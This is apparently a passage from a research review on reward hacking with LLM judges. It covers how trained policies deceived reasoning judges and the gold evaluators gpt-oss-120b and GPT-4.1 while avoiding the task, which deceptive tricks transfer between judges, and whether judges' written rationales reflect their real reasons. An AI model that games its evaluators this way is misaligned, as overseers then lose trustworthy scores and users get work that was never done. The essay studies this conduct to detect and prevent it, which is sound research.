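The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 was the judge for Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark in which the judge compares a model's response with one from a fixed baseline model. The benchmark also used different prompts from the experiment and a different format, since the training judge had scored one output at a time.

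The table shows how often each model beat the baseline, after Arena-Hard's adjustment for style. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts, which are mostly difficult technical questions. Both policies in the table started as Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Policy trained on a reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
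| Policy trained on a reasoning judge that scores single outputs | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

An 8-billion-parameter policy that had learned to avoid the task therefore scored higher on creative writing than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Nemotron, from the same Llama 3.1 family and nearly nine times as large, won only 36.4% of its comparisons.

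The deception does not always transfer this well. Policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard, although their gold scores had risen too. Liu and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the starting model.

The policy trained on a judge that compares pairs was the most effective at deceiving GPT-4.1. Each output's reward was the share of the other seven outputs in its group that it beat. Comparing so many pairs made training take about six times as long, so the researchers tried only one judge size (8 billion parameters) and one policy. As before, the policy trained on the answer-only version of the judge hacked the reward, while the one trained on the reasoning version scored well with gpt-oss-120b by deceiving it. Without the adjustment for style, that second policy beat Arena-Hard's baselines in 99.2% of creative-writing comparisons and 97.2%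 of comparisons on hard prompts.

The result on hard prompts also bears on commit-first judging, because Arena-Hard instructs the judge to write its own answer to these prompts before it evaluates the two responses. It gives no such instruction for creative writing, which could be one reason the policy trained on single scores did so much worse on hard prompts, though the tasks and the baseline were different too. The instruction did not stop the policy trained on pairs. In the one judgment the paper prints, GPT-4.1 wrote its "own" answer with both responses in view, and that answer was almost a copy of the policy's.

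### What made the gold scores rise

Liu and colleagues varied the judge's training to find out why reasoning judges led to high gold scores. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on the static test and what happened to the policies trained with that judge.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Answer-only, 14B, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
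| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitated gpt-oss-120b first | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitated gpt-oss-120b first | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator almost equally often (85.1 and 85.9). But the policies trained on the judge that had never seen gpt-oss-120b's reasoning hacked the reward, as did policies trained on answer-only judges. To keep the gold scores up, the judge therefore had to reason like the gold evaluator, not just reason aloud.

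Another test supports this. An ordinary Qwen3-4B model, with reasoning switched on but no training as a judge, quickly gave higher scores to the policies trained against it, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b showed only limited improvement.

Rubrics did not have the same effect as imitation. gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the answer-only judge received the list both during its own training and when it was used to train the policy. Policies still hacked this judge, although it had the highest agreement in the table. A list of the gold evaluator's criteria was apparently not enough for the judge to reproduce how that evaluator reaches a grade.

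The researchers also varied how long the judge reasoned. They trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and their agreement with the gold evaluator was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Policies trained on the low-effort judge won high scores from it sooner and hacked it more severely. The medium-effort judge led to higher gold scores, and the high-effort judge to the highest on average. Because the judges that reasoned longer also agreed more with the gold evaluator, the experiment can't separate the effects of longer reasoning and closer agreement. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples (125,000, against about 165,000 for the others).

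Liu and colleagues conclude that teaching a judge how to reach a verdict may be critical, because teaching it only which verdicts are right was not enough. This fairly describes what raised the gold scores, but the policy they inspected earned its high scores by deception, which suggests a less encouraging explanation. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b may also learn its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the judge is likely to work on gpt-oss-120b. A judge trained another way has different weaknesses, and a policy that exploits those gets a lower gold score because its tricks don't work on gpt-oss-120b.

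This explanation fits the fourth prediction from the human evidence, that reasoning shaped to please a particular evaluator inherits that evaluator's errors. It also fits the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges learned without a gold evaluator's reasoning and usually produced worse policies than answer-only judges. But GPT-4.1 was also deceived, which was not part of the prediction, so models from more than one training process must share some of the weakness.

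Both explanations could be partly right. Before the steep rise, gold scores increased slowly and did not collapse, which may have been real improvement. The output the paper prints from this policy comes from step 1,100, after the steep rise had begun, so it can't show how the policy earned its earlier scores.

### Why a high gold score is not evidence of quality here

Researchers usually detect reward hacking by looking for a gap between two scores. Let q be an output's true quality, and let b and g be the amounts by which the training judge and the gold evaluator overrate it. The gap is then

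(q + b) − (q + g) = b − g

so q cancels out. If an output deserves a 1 and both models give it a 9, each is wrong by 8 points and the gap is zero.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) defends this method by arguing that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or remove a growing gap between their scores. That is true, but in the gpt-oss experiment the gold evaluator's bias seems not to have been fixed. Its error seems to have grown during training because the policy produced more and more outputs of a kind the evaluator overrates. The two scores then rose together, as they would have if the policy had really improved.

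The gold score was therefore useful only for detecting hacking that gpt-oss-120b could recognise. The fall in gold scores is fairly strong evidence that the policies trained with answer-only judges got worse, but the rise in scores is not evidence that the policies trained with reasoning judges got better. Anyone who reads the outputs of the policy that the researchers inspected can see that it didn't do the work.

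Liu and colleagues did not collect human ratings, and they had no gold evaluator that could detect the deception. We therefore don't know how good the other policies trained on reasoning judges were, how many of them used the same strategy, or which of the two kinds of judge produced better policies. A policy that peaks early and then declines could be more useful at its peak than one that learns to refuse everything.

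Benchmarks scored by a model can hide reward hacking in the same way. In the experiment with planted biases, one policy learned to praise its own answers. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33.3. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have preferred the hacked model.

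This matters because developers also use such scores to choose training methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose main reward came from a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text. Ratings in the developer's own arena peaked early and then collapsed under the first version of the training method, as the policy exploited the reward model, but rose throughout under the final version. The collapse was a useful warning, but a steady rise is less conclusive if a model supplies the ratings, since the policies in the gpt-oss experiment also produced steadily rising scores.

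### Would more evaluators have caught it?

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared the judge's decisions with those of a panel of three evaluators from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Each panel member agreed with human experts about as well as human experts typically agree with each other. The researchers measured how many of the criteria the judge newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members.

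This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The policy trained with the gpt-oss-120b judge also kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

gpt-oss-120b therefore held up much better here than it did as the gold evaluator for Liu and colleagues. The lists of criteria may explain the difference. A criterion such as "mentions the maximum daily dose" requires specific content, and an output that declines the task doesn't contain it. The rubrics that failed in the gpt-oss experiment went to an answer-only judge that gave a single overall score, so it could overlook an unmet criterion. But the two experiments also used different prompts, policies and amounts of training, and nobody has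 tested this explanation directly.

The panel also missed flaws in the trained policy's answers. When its three models used the criteria, they preferred the trained policy's answer to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the criteria they preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Adding evaluators doesn't help if they all apply the same incomplete standard.

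### Which tricks carry over to other judges

Wang's maths experiment may help explain why some deceptions work on many judges. Wang showed a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge were hardly more likely to fool the Llama judge than the policy's original wrong answers were. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges carried over in part, closing between 7% and 36% of the gap between the Llama judge's starting false-positive rate and 100%. The true figures for the strongest judge are probably a little lower, because the automatic marking marked some correct answers wrong.

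A weak judge accepts almost anything, so training against it doesn't push a policy to become convincing. A stronger judge rejects crude mistakes, so training favours the wrong answers it still accepts, which are more likely to convince other judges too. In the self-play experiment on school maths, a policy's wrong answers also fooled judges from other companies.

If the same holds for reasoning judges, they may be harder to fool but produce policies whose deceptions are harder to detect. The Arena-Hard result fits this, but the direct evidence is thin because Wang's judges did not reason and the experiment tested transfer to only one other judge.

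### Retraining the judge, or giving it an opponent

Liu and colleagues suggest that developers keep updating the judge while the policy trains, and that they use several judges or sets of instructions. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) describes a system that updates its judge in this way. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learns to write abstracts while a much larger Qwen3 judge trains alongside it. The judge also trains on the policy's earlier outputs so that it can still detect old tricks. Its accuracy on the latest outputs repeatedly fell and then recovered, which suggests that each new trick worked only briefly. The researchers evaluated the results with five LLM judges and with people, rather than relying on the judge used in training.

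This system uses human reference samples to show the judge which texts are genuine. Updating a judge can only remove a weakness that the source of its labels doesn't share, and in the gpt-oss experiment the grades treated as correct came from gpt-oss-120b. If Liu and colleagues had retrained their judges on its grades for the deceptive outputs, the judges would have learned to give those outputs a 9.

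Adding a critic can help without any new labels. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on difficult maths problems in two ways, both with a weaker Gemini model as the judge and with the correct answers used only to measure accuracy. When the judge saw only the policy's solution, its approval kept rising while the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. In the other version, the policy also acted as a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy then reached 74.7% and largely stayed there, and the judge remained good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. For comparison, rewarding the policy for correct answers gave 77.3%.

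The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques. They tested limits of up to 150 words, but note that a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error.

On an open-ended task, a critic could point out that the policy had not done what the user asked, which gpt-oss-120b missed on its own. Kenton and colleagues tested only maths, so we don't know whether a critic would have exposed the deception or whether the judge would have accepted the criticism.

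## Why did a second training experiment find the opposite?

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories. In seven of their eight comparisons, the gold evaluator gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained on an answer-only judge than to the one trained on a reasoning judge of the same size. This reverses the ranking that Liu and colleagues found with gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because in each experiment the judges built most like the gold evaluator were more successful.

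### How the experiment worked

The gold evaluator was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. It learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the story in each pair with more votes, without writing any reasoning. It then labelled about 22,000 pairs, and Raychev and colleagues used those labels to train judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the labels, and the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning.

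The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained by online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the training program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. For each remaining pair, let w be the story the judge preferred and l the other one. Training reduced the loss

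ℓ = −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where π is the probability that the policy gives a story, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes w more likely and l less likely. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference copy.

A wrong verdict swaps w and l, so it pushes the policy towards the worse story. Pairs also differ in how hard they push the policy and in which direction, so two judges with the same accuracy can train very different policies if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

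Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, each policy wrote stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the gold evaluator compared stories from different policies and stages. Raychev and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one policy is rated D points above another, it should win a share

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their comparisons, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points.

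### Which judges trained the better policies

The table shows how far ahead the answer-only judge's policy was when each policy was at its best. It was ahead even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on the static test at every size.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
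| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each policy's five best ratings instead of using only the best one reduces the lead to 107 points but leaves the same seven winners.

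Five of the eight intervals exclude zero, but the intervals understate the uncertainty because they account only for chance in which comparisons the gold evaluator made. Raychev and colleagues trained each policy once, so we don't know how much the ratings would change if they repeated the training. Half of the settings also use the 4-billion-parameter judges, so a quirk in either judge could affect four rows of the table. Ratings could also change quickly. One policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, an increase about as large as the average lead.

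The size of the judge mattered about as much as whether it reasoned. In a formula fitted to all 16 policies, doubling the judge's size added 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge (peak rating 1,507) did slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter answer-only judge (1,488).

Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more of what they had gained, with ratings falling by an average of 130 points from peak to end, compared with 60 for policies trained on answer-only judges. In one run, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from the policy's own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These opposite movements are the usual pattern of reward hacking, although only their directions can be compared because the two ratings use separate scales.

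Larger policies reached this point sooner. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster, though the experiment can't confirm that this was the cause.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

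Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The policy trained with the 250-step judge was better than the one trained with the more accurate 300-step judge.

One possible reason is that the last 50 steps taught the judge habits that work on Reddit stories but not on stories written by a policy. Its training rewarded only verdicts, so it could have learned reasoning that reaches the right verdict only on familiar material. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. The comparison used 40,000 training prompts instead of the usual 90,000, and because each condition was run only once, the difference could be chance.

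### Were the stories better?

No people compared the stories, so the ranking depends on the gold evaluator's judgments, and there is some reason to doubt them. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the answer-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. An evaluator that sees only two stories at a time can't detect how often a line recurs across all of them.

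Raychev and colleagues also asked a second model, Qwen3-235B, to compare 80 pairs of stories. Each pair had one story from a policy trained with an answer-only judge and one from a policy trained with a reasoning judge, both at their peaks. It preferred the story from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 pairs (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%). Raychev and colleagues call this result inconclusive, and it leaves open which kind of judge trains better writers.

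Qwen3-235B's choices are more useful for judging the size of the lead. The pairs came from the two settings where the answer-only judge's policy led by 135 and 269 points. If Qwen3-235B had shared the gold evaluator's preferences, it should have chosen that policy in about 27 of 40 pairs in the first setting and 33 of 40 in the second. It chose that policy in only 17 and 25. Picking each policy at its highest gold rating probably inflates the expected figures somewhat, and Qwen3-235B also had different instructions. Still, much of the lead seems to be specific to the gold evaluator.

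### The two experiments side by side

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | General instructions, including essays | Short stories |
| Gold evaluator | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons at length | Qwen3-32B, which answers at once |
| Training of answer-only judges | Imitated the gold evaluator's scores | Imitated the gold evaluator's verdicts |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
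| Policy algorithm | GRPO | Online DPO |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Higher gold ratings | Policies trained on the larger reasoning judges | Policies trained on answer-only judges, in 7 of 8 settings |

Reasoning judges did better in the experiment where the gold evaluator reasoned, and answer-only judges did better in the one where it answered immediately. Both rankings could therefore be explained by how closely the judges resembled the evaluator, regardless of how reasoning affects the policies' true quality. This explanation is inferred from comparing the two experiments, and neither team tested it.

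A judge's similarity to the gold evaluator could have this effect for the reason already suggested for the gpt-oss results, which is that the two share weaknesses that a policy can exploit without losing points.

Raychev and colleagues raise a related possibility about their own result, that training on Reddit stories may change a judge's preferences mainly for similar stories. As the policy's stories become less like those, the judge may revert to the preferences of the original Qwen3 model. If the gold evaluator does the same, it may agree with the answer-only judges because they share those preferences. They suggest checking this by comparing the gold evaluator with the original 32-billion-parameter model on stories by people and on stories from early and late in a policy's training. They also acknowledge that they had no gold evaluator with reasoning to compare against.

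A shared format between judge and gold evaluator can't explain the opposite results by itself. Some of Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges were trained only with reinforcement learning, and policies hacked them even though the gold evaluator also reasoned. Qwen3-235B answered without reasoning aloud, like the story experiment's gold evaluator, but didn't share its strong preference. Among untrained 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked higher under the answer-only evaluator than the policy trained against the answer-only judge (542 against 476), although that peak was one unusually high rating.

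A narrower version fits these results better. The judges that did better had imitated everything their gold evaluator wrote, which was reasoning and scores for Liu and colleagues' judges and only a verdict for the answer-only judges in the story experiment. The judges that did worse had imitated only part of the evaluator's output or had learned from rewards instead. This too is an inference, and with only two gold evaluators, it could easily be a coincidence.

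### A third experiment that doesn't fit

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reasoning judge with a conventional reward model as the source of reward for training policies on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. The reasoning judge was less accurate on a static test of cultural and creative writing (57.5% against 64.7%), probably because it was trained on far fewer examples. But it produced the better policy, as scored by another conventional reward model. When training started from a base model, the reasoning judge's policy scored 3.84 and the other scored 2.83.

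If likeness to the evaluator decided the ranking, the conventional reward model should have won. The 3.84 and 2.83 are weak evidence against that explanation, however, because the policy trained on the conventional reward model had collapsed into gibberish, which almost any evaluator would mark down. (WritingBench, a public benchmark, did not. It gave the gibberish policy 8.87 out of 10 and the better policy 8.29.)

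A second pair of policies started from a model that could already write well, and the gap between their evaluator scores was smaller, at 3.93 to 3.69. People compared the two policies on 166 prompts. They preferred the reasoning judge's policy 28 times and the other 18 times, and called the remaining 120 a tie. A split of 28 to 18 could easily be due to chance. The two policies also trained with different algorithms, so the judge may not have caused even the difference in the evaluator's scores.

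### Domain, training method and length

*Writing-Zero* does count against the idea that answer-only judges won in the story experiment because stories are a matter of taste. It also tested creative writing, and its reasoning judge did at least as well as the answer-only one.

Differences in how the judges were trained may better explain the conflicting results. Raychev and colleagues stress that they compared two complete training methods and did not isolate the effect of reasoning. All their reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues also found that policies hacked judges trained that way. The successful judges in the gpt-oss experiment had been trained to imitate an evaluator's reasoning. This wasn't possible in the story experiment because its gold evaluator didn't write out any reasoning.

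The answer-only judges learned by imitation in both experiments, yet policies hacked them badly in one and did well with them in the other. The amount of training could explain the difference. Each policy in the story experiment wrote about 177,000 stories (460 steps of 384 stories), while a full run in the gpt-oss experiment involved at least 1.2 million outputs.

Liu and colleagues found that gold scores under answer-only judges rose before they fell, and the story experiment may have ended before the fall. With 4-billion-parameter policies, the runs with the three largest answer-only judges peaked between steps 420 and 460, at the end of the record. Lowering β, which sets how closely the policy is tied to its reference copy, also raised the policy's peak gold rating, from below 400 with the largest β to above 1,100 with the smallest. If the policy had already over-optimised against its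 judge, more freedom should have lowered that rating.

Length can't explain why policies trained on reasoning judges were already declining in the story experiment, but the missing imitation might. Together, these two differences could explain the whole conflict without likeness. Likeness is the simpler explanation because it would account for both results by itself, but the existing data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

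### Does reasoning only help a judge tell right from wrong?

Reasoning might protect a judge simply by making it better at telling good outputs from bad ones. If so, an equally accurate answer-only judge would be just as hard to exploit, and a developer could use a larger model instead of a reasoning one.

Wang's experiment on school maths problems tested how much this ability matters. It covered 12 pairings of a policy and an answer-only judge. Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. To measure how deeply the policy then fooled the judge, Wang used

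h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the judge's false-positive rate at the start and F is its rate late in training. One judge with 3 billion parameters went from accepting 26.5% of wrong answers to accepting 86%, so h was 0.595/0.735, or 0.81.

Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The true interval is probably wider, because the 12 pairings share policies and judges. AUC left much of the variation unexplained. With the same policy, a Llama judge and a Qwen judge had almost the same AUC (0.842 and 0.844), but h was 0.67 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen.

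The result could instead depend on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Wang found a weaker correlation between that gap and h (−0.30), but 12 pairings were too few to tell which explanation is right. None of the judges reasoned, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning has an effect beyond AUC.

In the training experiments with reasoning judges, the more accurate judges produced worse policies in most of the story comparisons and in *Writing-Zero*, which suggests that accuracy alone doesn't determine how well a judge trains a policy. But those accuracy figures came from texts that the policy hadn't written, whereas Wang measured each judge on the answers of the policy it was about to train. A reasoning judge could be more accurate on Reddit stories but less accurate on a policy's stories, in which case accuracy would still explain the result. Raychev and colleagues' records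 don't allow a reliable check of this.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a policy on maths problems with known answers, so they didn't have to rely on an unreliable gold evaluator. A rule-based program first compared each answer with the known answer. A model then reviewed the answers that the program rejected, because some were correct but written in an unusual form.

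One of these models was a small reasoning judge. Extra training raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of policy training, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy fell. The policy had learned to answer with gibberish or a single symbol, such as an opening bracket. When the same judge was used without the extra training, the policy did not hack it during that run.

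An answer-only judge called xVerify-3B was not hacked either. Its rewards stayed within half a percentage point of GPT-4o's check against the reference answers. But it was also the more accurate judge. It recognised 78% of correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct, so its resistance could come from its accuracy.

A static test by Huang and colleagues compared more closely matched judges. General-verifier, a reasoning judge, was at least as accurate as xVerify-3B. Of the answers it accepted, 90% were correct, and it accepted 86% of all correct answers. The researchers gave both judges worthless answers designed to fool them. When these opened with a sentence such as an assurance that the answer was correct, General-verifier accepted 22.1% and xVerify-3B accepted 0.2%. When they contained only an explanation, General-verifier accepted 28.5% and xVerify-3B accepted 1.1%.

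Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can steer the reasoning a judge writes before its verdict, which an answer-only judge doesn't produce. That would make reasoning a weakness that measuring accuracy wouldn't detect. But different teams trained the two judges on different data, and reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model, also reasoned before its verdict but accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in each of the six main categories of attack.

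### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the format of the judge and the format of the gold evaluator separately. Researchers could train two gold evaluators from the same model on the same human preferences, one that reasons before answering and one that answers immediately. Both would label the same outputs. On each set of labels, the researchers would train four judges, one for each combination of format (reasoning or answer-only) and training method (imitation or reinforcement learning). An answer-only evaluator has no reasoning to imitate, so the reasoning judges trained on its labels would need explanations from another model, filtered to keep those that reach the evaluator's verdict.

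This gives eight judges. Each would train several copies of the same policy, using the same algorithm, for long enough for any fall in quality to appear. Gold evaluators and human readers would then compare the policies trained on reasoning judges with those trained on answer-only judges. The explanations imply different winners.

| Explanation | Reasoning evaluator | Answer-only evaluator | Human readers |
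|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to the evaluator | Reasoning judge's policy | Answer-only judge's policy | No consistent winner |
| Reasoning protects the judge | Reasoning judge's policy | Reasoning judge's policy | Reasoning judge's policy |
| Reasoning exposes the judge | Answer-only judge's policy | Answer-only judge's policy | Answer-only judge's policy |
| Only the training method matters | No consistent winner | No consistent winner | No consistent winner |

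If the training method explains the opposite results, judges trained by imitation should differ from judges trained with rewards, whether or not they reason aloud. A persuasive enough deception could fool both evaluators, as one fooled gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so the human readers are essential.

To test whether reasoning's only effect is to make a judge better at telling good outputs from bad ones, the researchers could save each judge at many points in its training, as Raychev and colleagues did. They could then pair a reasoning judge with an answer-only judge that has the same AUC on the policy's starting outputs. If reasoning has no other effect, policies should fool both judges to the same degree.

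Part of the experiment should use maths, where an answer key can replace the gold evaluator. It should also include a policy rewarded directly for correct answers. Wang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy this way, and it became 5.4 percentage points more accurate on new problems. The same policy made no clear gain with any of the judges, so the problem was the judges and not the policy's capacity to learn.

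The compute needed depends heavily on the scale. A full run by Liu and colleagues with a reasoning judge took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, or nearly 7,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, training three policies on each of eight judges would take about 184,000 GPU-hours. Wang's whole study, with 46 training runs, took about 67 GPU-hours, using small models and judges that wrote a single word. A small maths version would therefore be feasible even if reasoning judges needed many times more compute.

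A much easier first step, which needs no training, is to have human readers compare stories. Raychev and colleagues still have stories that some of their policies wrote at their peaks. The gold evaluator's ratings imply that the answer-only judges' policies should win about two-thirds of comparisons on average, and roughly 100 comparisons would be enough to tell that from an even split.

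## Do a judge's written reasons make it accountable?

A developer who wants to know why a judge preferred one output can read its rationale. That makes the judge accountable only if the rationale reflects what influenced the verdict and someone examines it and acts on what they find. If a judge picks an essay because it is longer but writes that the argument is clearer, a reader of the rationale won't learn that the judge is biased toward longer essays.

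### Cues that judges leave out

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether AI judges' rationales mention irrelevant claims that sway their verdicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They picked the better text in each pair and gave a short reason. The prompt also made a claim about each text, for example that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. The researchers then swapped the two claims and asked the models again.

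The table shows how often the judge chose the first text in some of these tests.

| Judge and texts | Claims | First text has the favoured claim | Second text has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answers | 2025 or 1950 | 72% | 42% |
| Gemini, answers | 2025 or 1950 | 58% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 77% | 61% |
| Gemini, stories | 2025 or 1950 | 77% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, answers | Expert or unknown author | 62% | 44% |
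| Gemini, stories | Human or language model | 83% | 61% |

In the first row, swapping the dates changed GPT-4o's verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs. Yet no rationale in any of the tests mentioned the claims. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

Preferring a newer answer is sometimes reasonable, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But a judge that used the date for that reason could have said so, and the concern hardly applies to short stories.

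The prompt required the choice before the reason, so the reasons could not have influenced the choices. The experiment therefore shows that explanations given after a verdict can be misleading, but not that a judge that reasons first would leave out the same cues.

Judges mention some of the cues that sway them. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges cited fake references as a reason for preferring an answer, but never mentioned that they favoured answers presented as refined versions. A developer who reads the rationales could discover the first bias but not the second.

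### People do this too

Before the jam experiment, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett studied whether people know the causes of their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), they described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

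Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, a failure that Johansson's group called choice blindness. Many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made.

Newell and Shanks object that the shoppers may have been right to deny that position influenced their choice of stockings. If they looked from left to right and took the last pair because it was no worse than the others, position affected the choice only through the order in which they looked. A mild preference between two strangers' faces is also easy to forget. These experiments still show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice, but they don't prove that people are generally unaware of their reasons.

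### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

Reasoning written before a verdict can influence it, but it may still be incomplete. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave five language models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Bias in the models' written reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in their answers (below 0.6 in most cases). But when the researchers put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. The models therefore used the reasoning they were given, even though the reasoning they wrote themselves was an unreliable guide to their biases. The study did not test the models as judges.

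A developer can test whether reasoning changes a verdict by running the same judge with and without it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a judge to check safety and policy compliance, makes this comparison part of the reward. The judge earns a bonus when reasoning corrects a wrong verdict, and the reward has a separate value for cases where reasoning makes a right verdict wrong. The comparison shows whether reasoning changed the verdict, but not which parts of the reasoning did. A judge might write three good reasons but change its verdict because of a fourth it never mentions.

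Commit-first judging avoids some of this uncertainty, because anyone can check whether the judge accepted only candidates that matched its own written answer.

Another option is to examine the judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a verdict, instead of its written reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested this on 64 open models in *Opening LLM Judges*. When a judge wrongly preferred an answer because of its position or length, they could often still recover the right preference from its activations. The method has to be trained on human labels, and it gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

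### Rewarding the right reasons

Even an accurate rationale does little good if nobody acts on it. Most reasoning judges, including the one in *JURIST* (2026) that evaluates computer programs, are still rewarded only for correct verdicts.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example of what such a reward can miss. A user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Response A left out the name and exceeded the limit, so human experts preferred response B. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The stronger model, o3, checked the length and identified the missing name. The weaker one, o3-mini, cited B's emoji and the heading that described its advertisements as under 100 characters. Both verdicts were right, but a policy could fool o3-mini just by adding that heading to advertisements that are too long.

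To reward better reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues used a set of human preferences that came with written explanations. They had GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points. The judge being trained listed its own reasons in order of importance before its verdict, and another model matched them to the human points. If the verdict was wrong, the reward was zero. If it was right, the reward was

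R = (1/H) Σ P(k)

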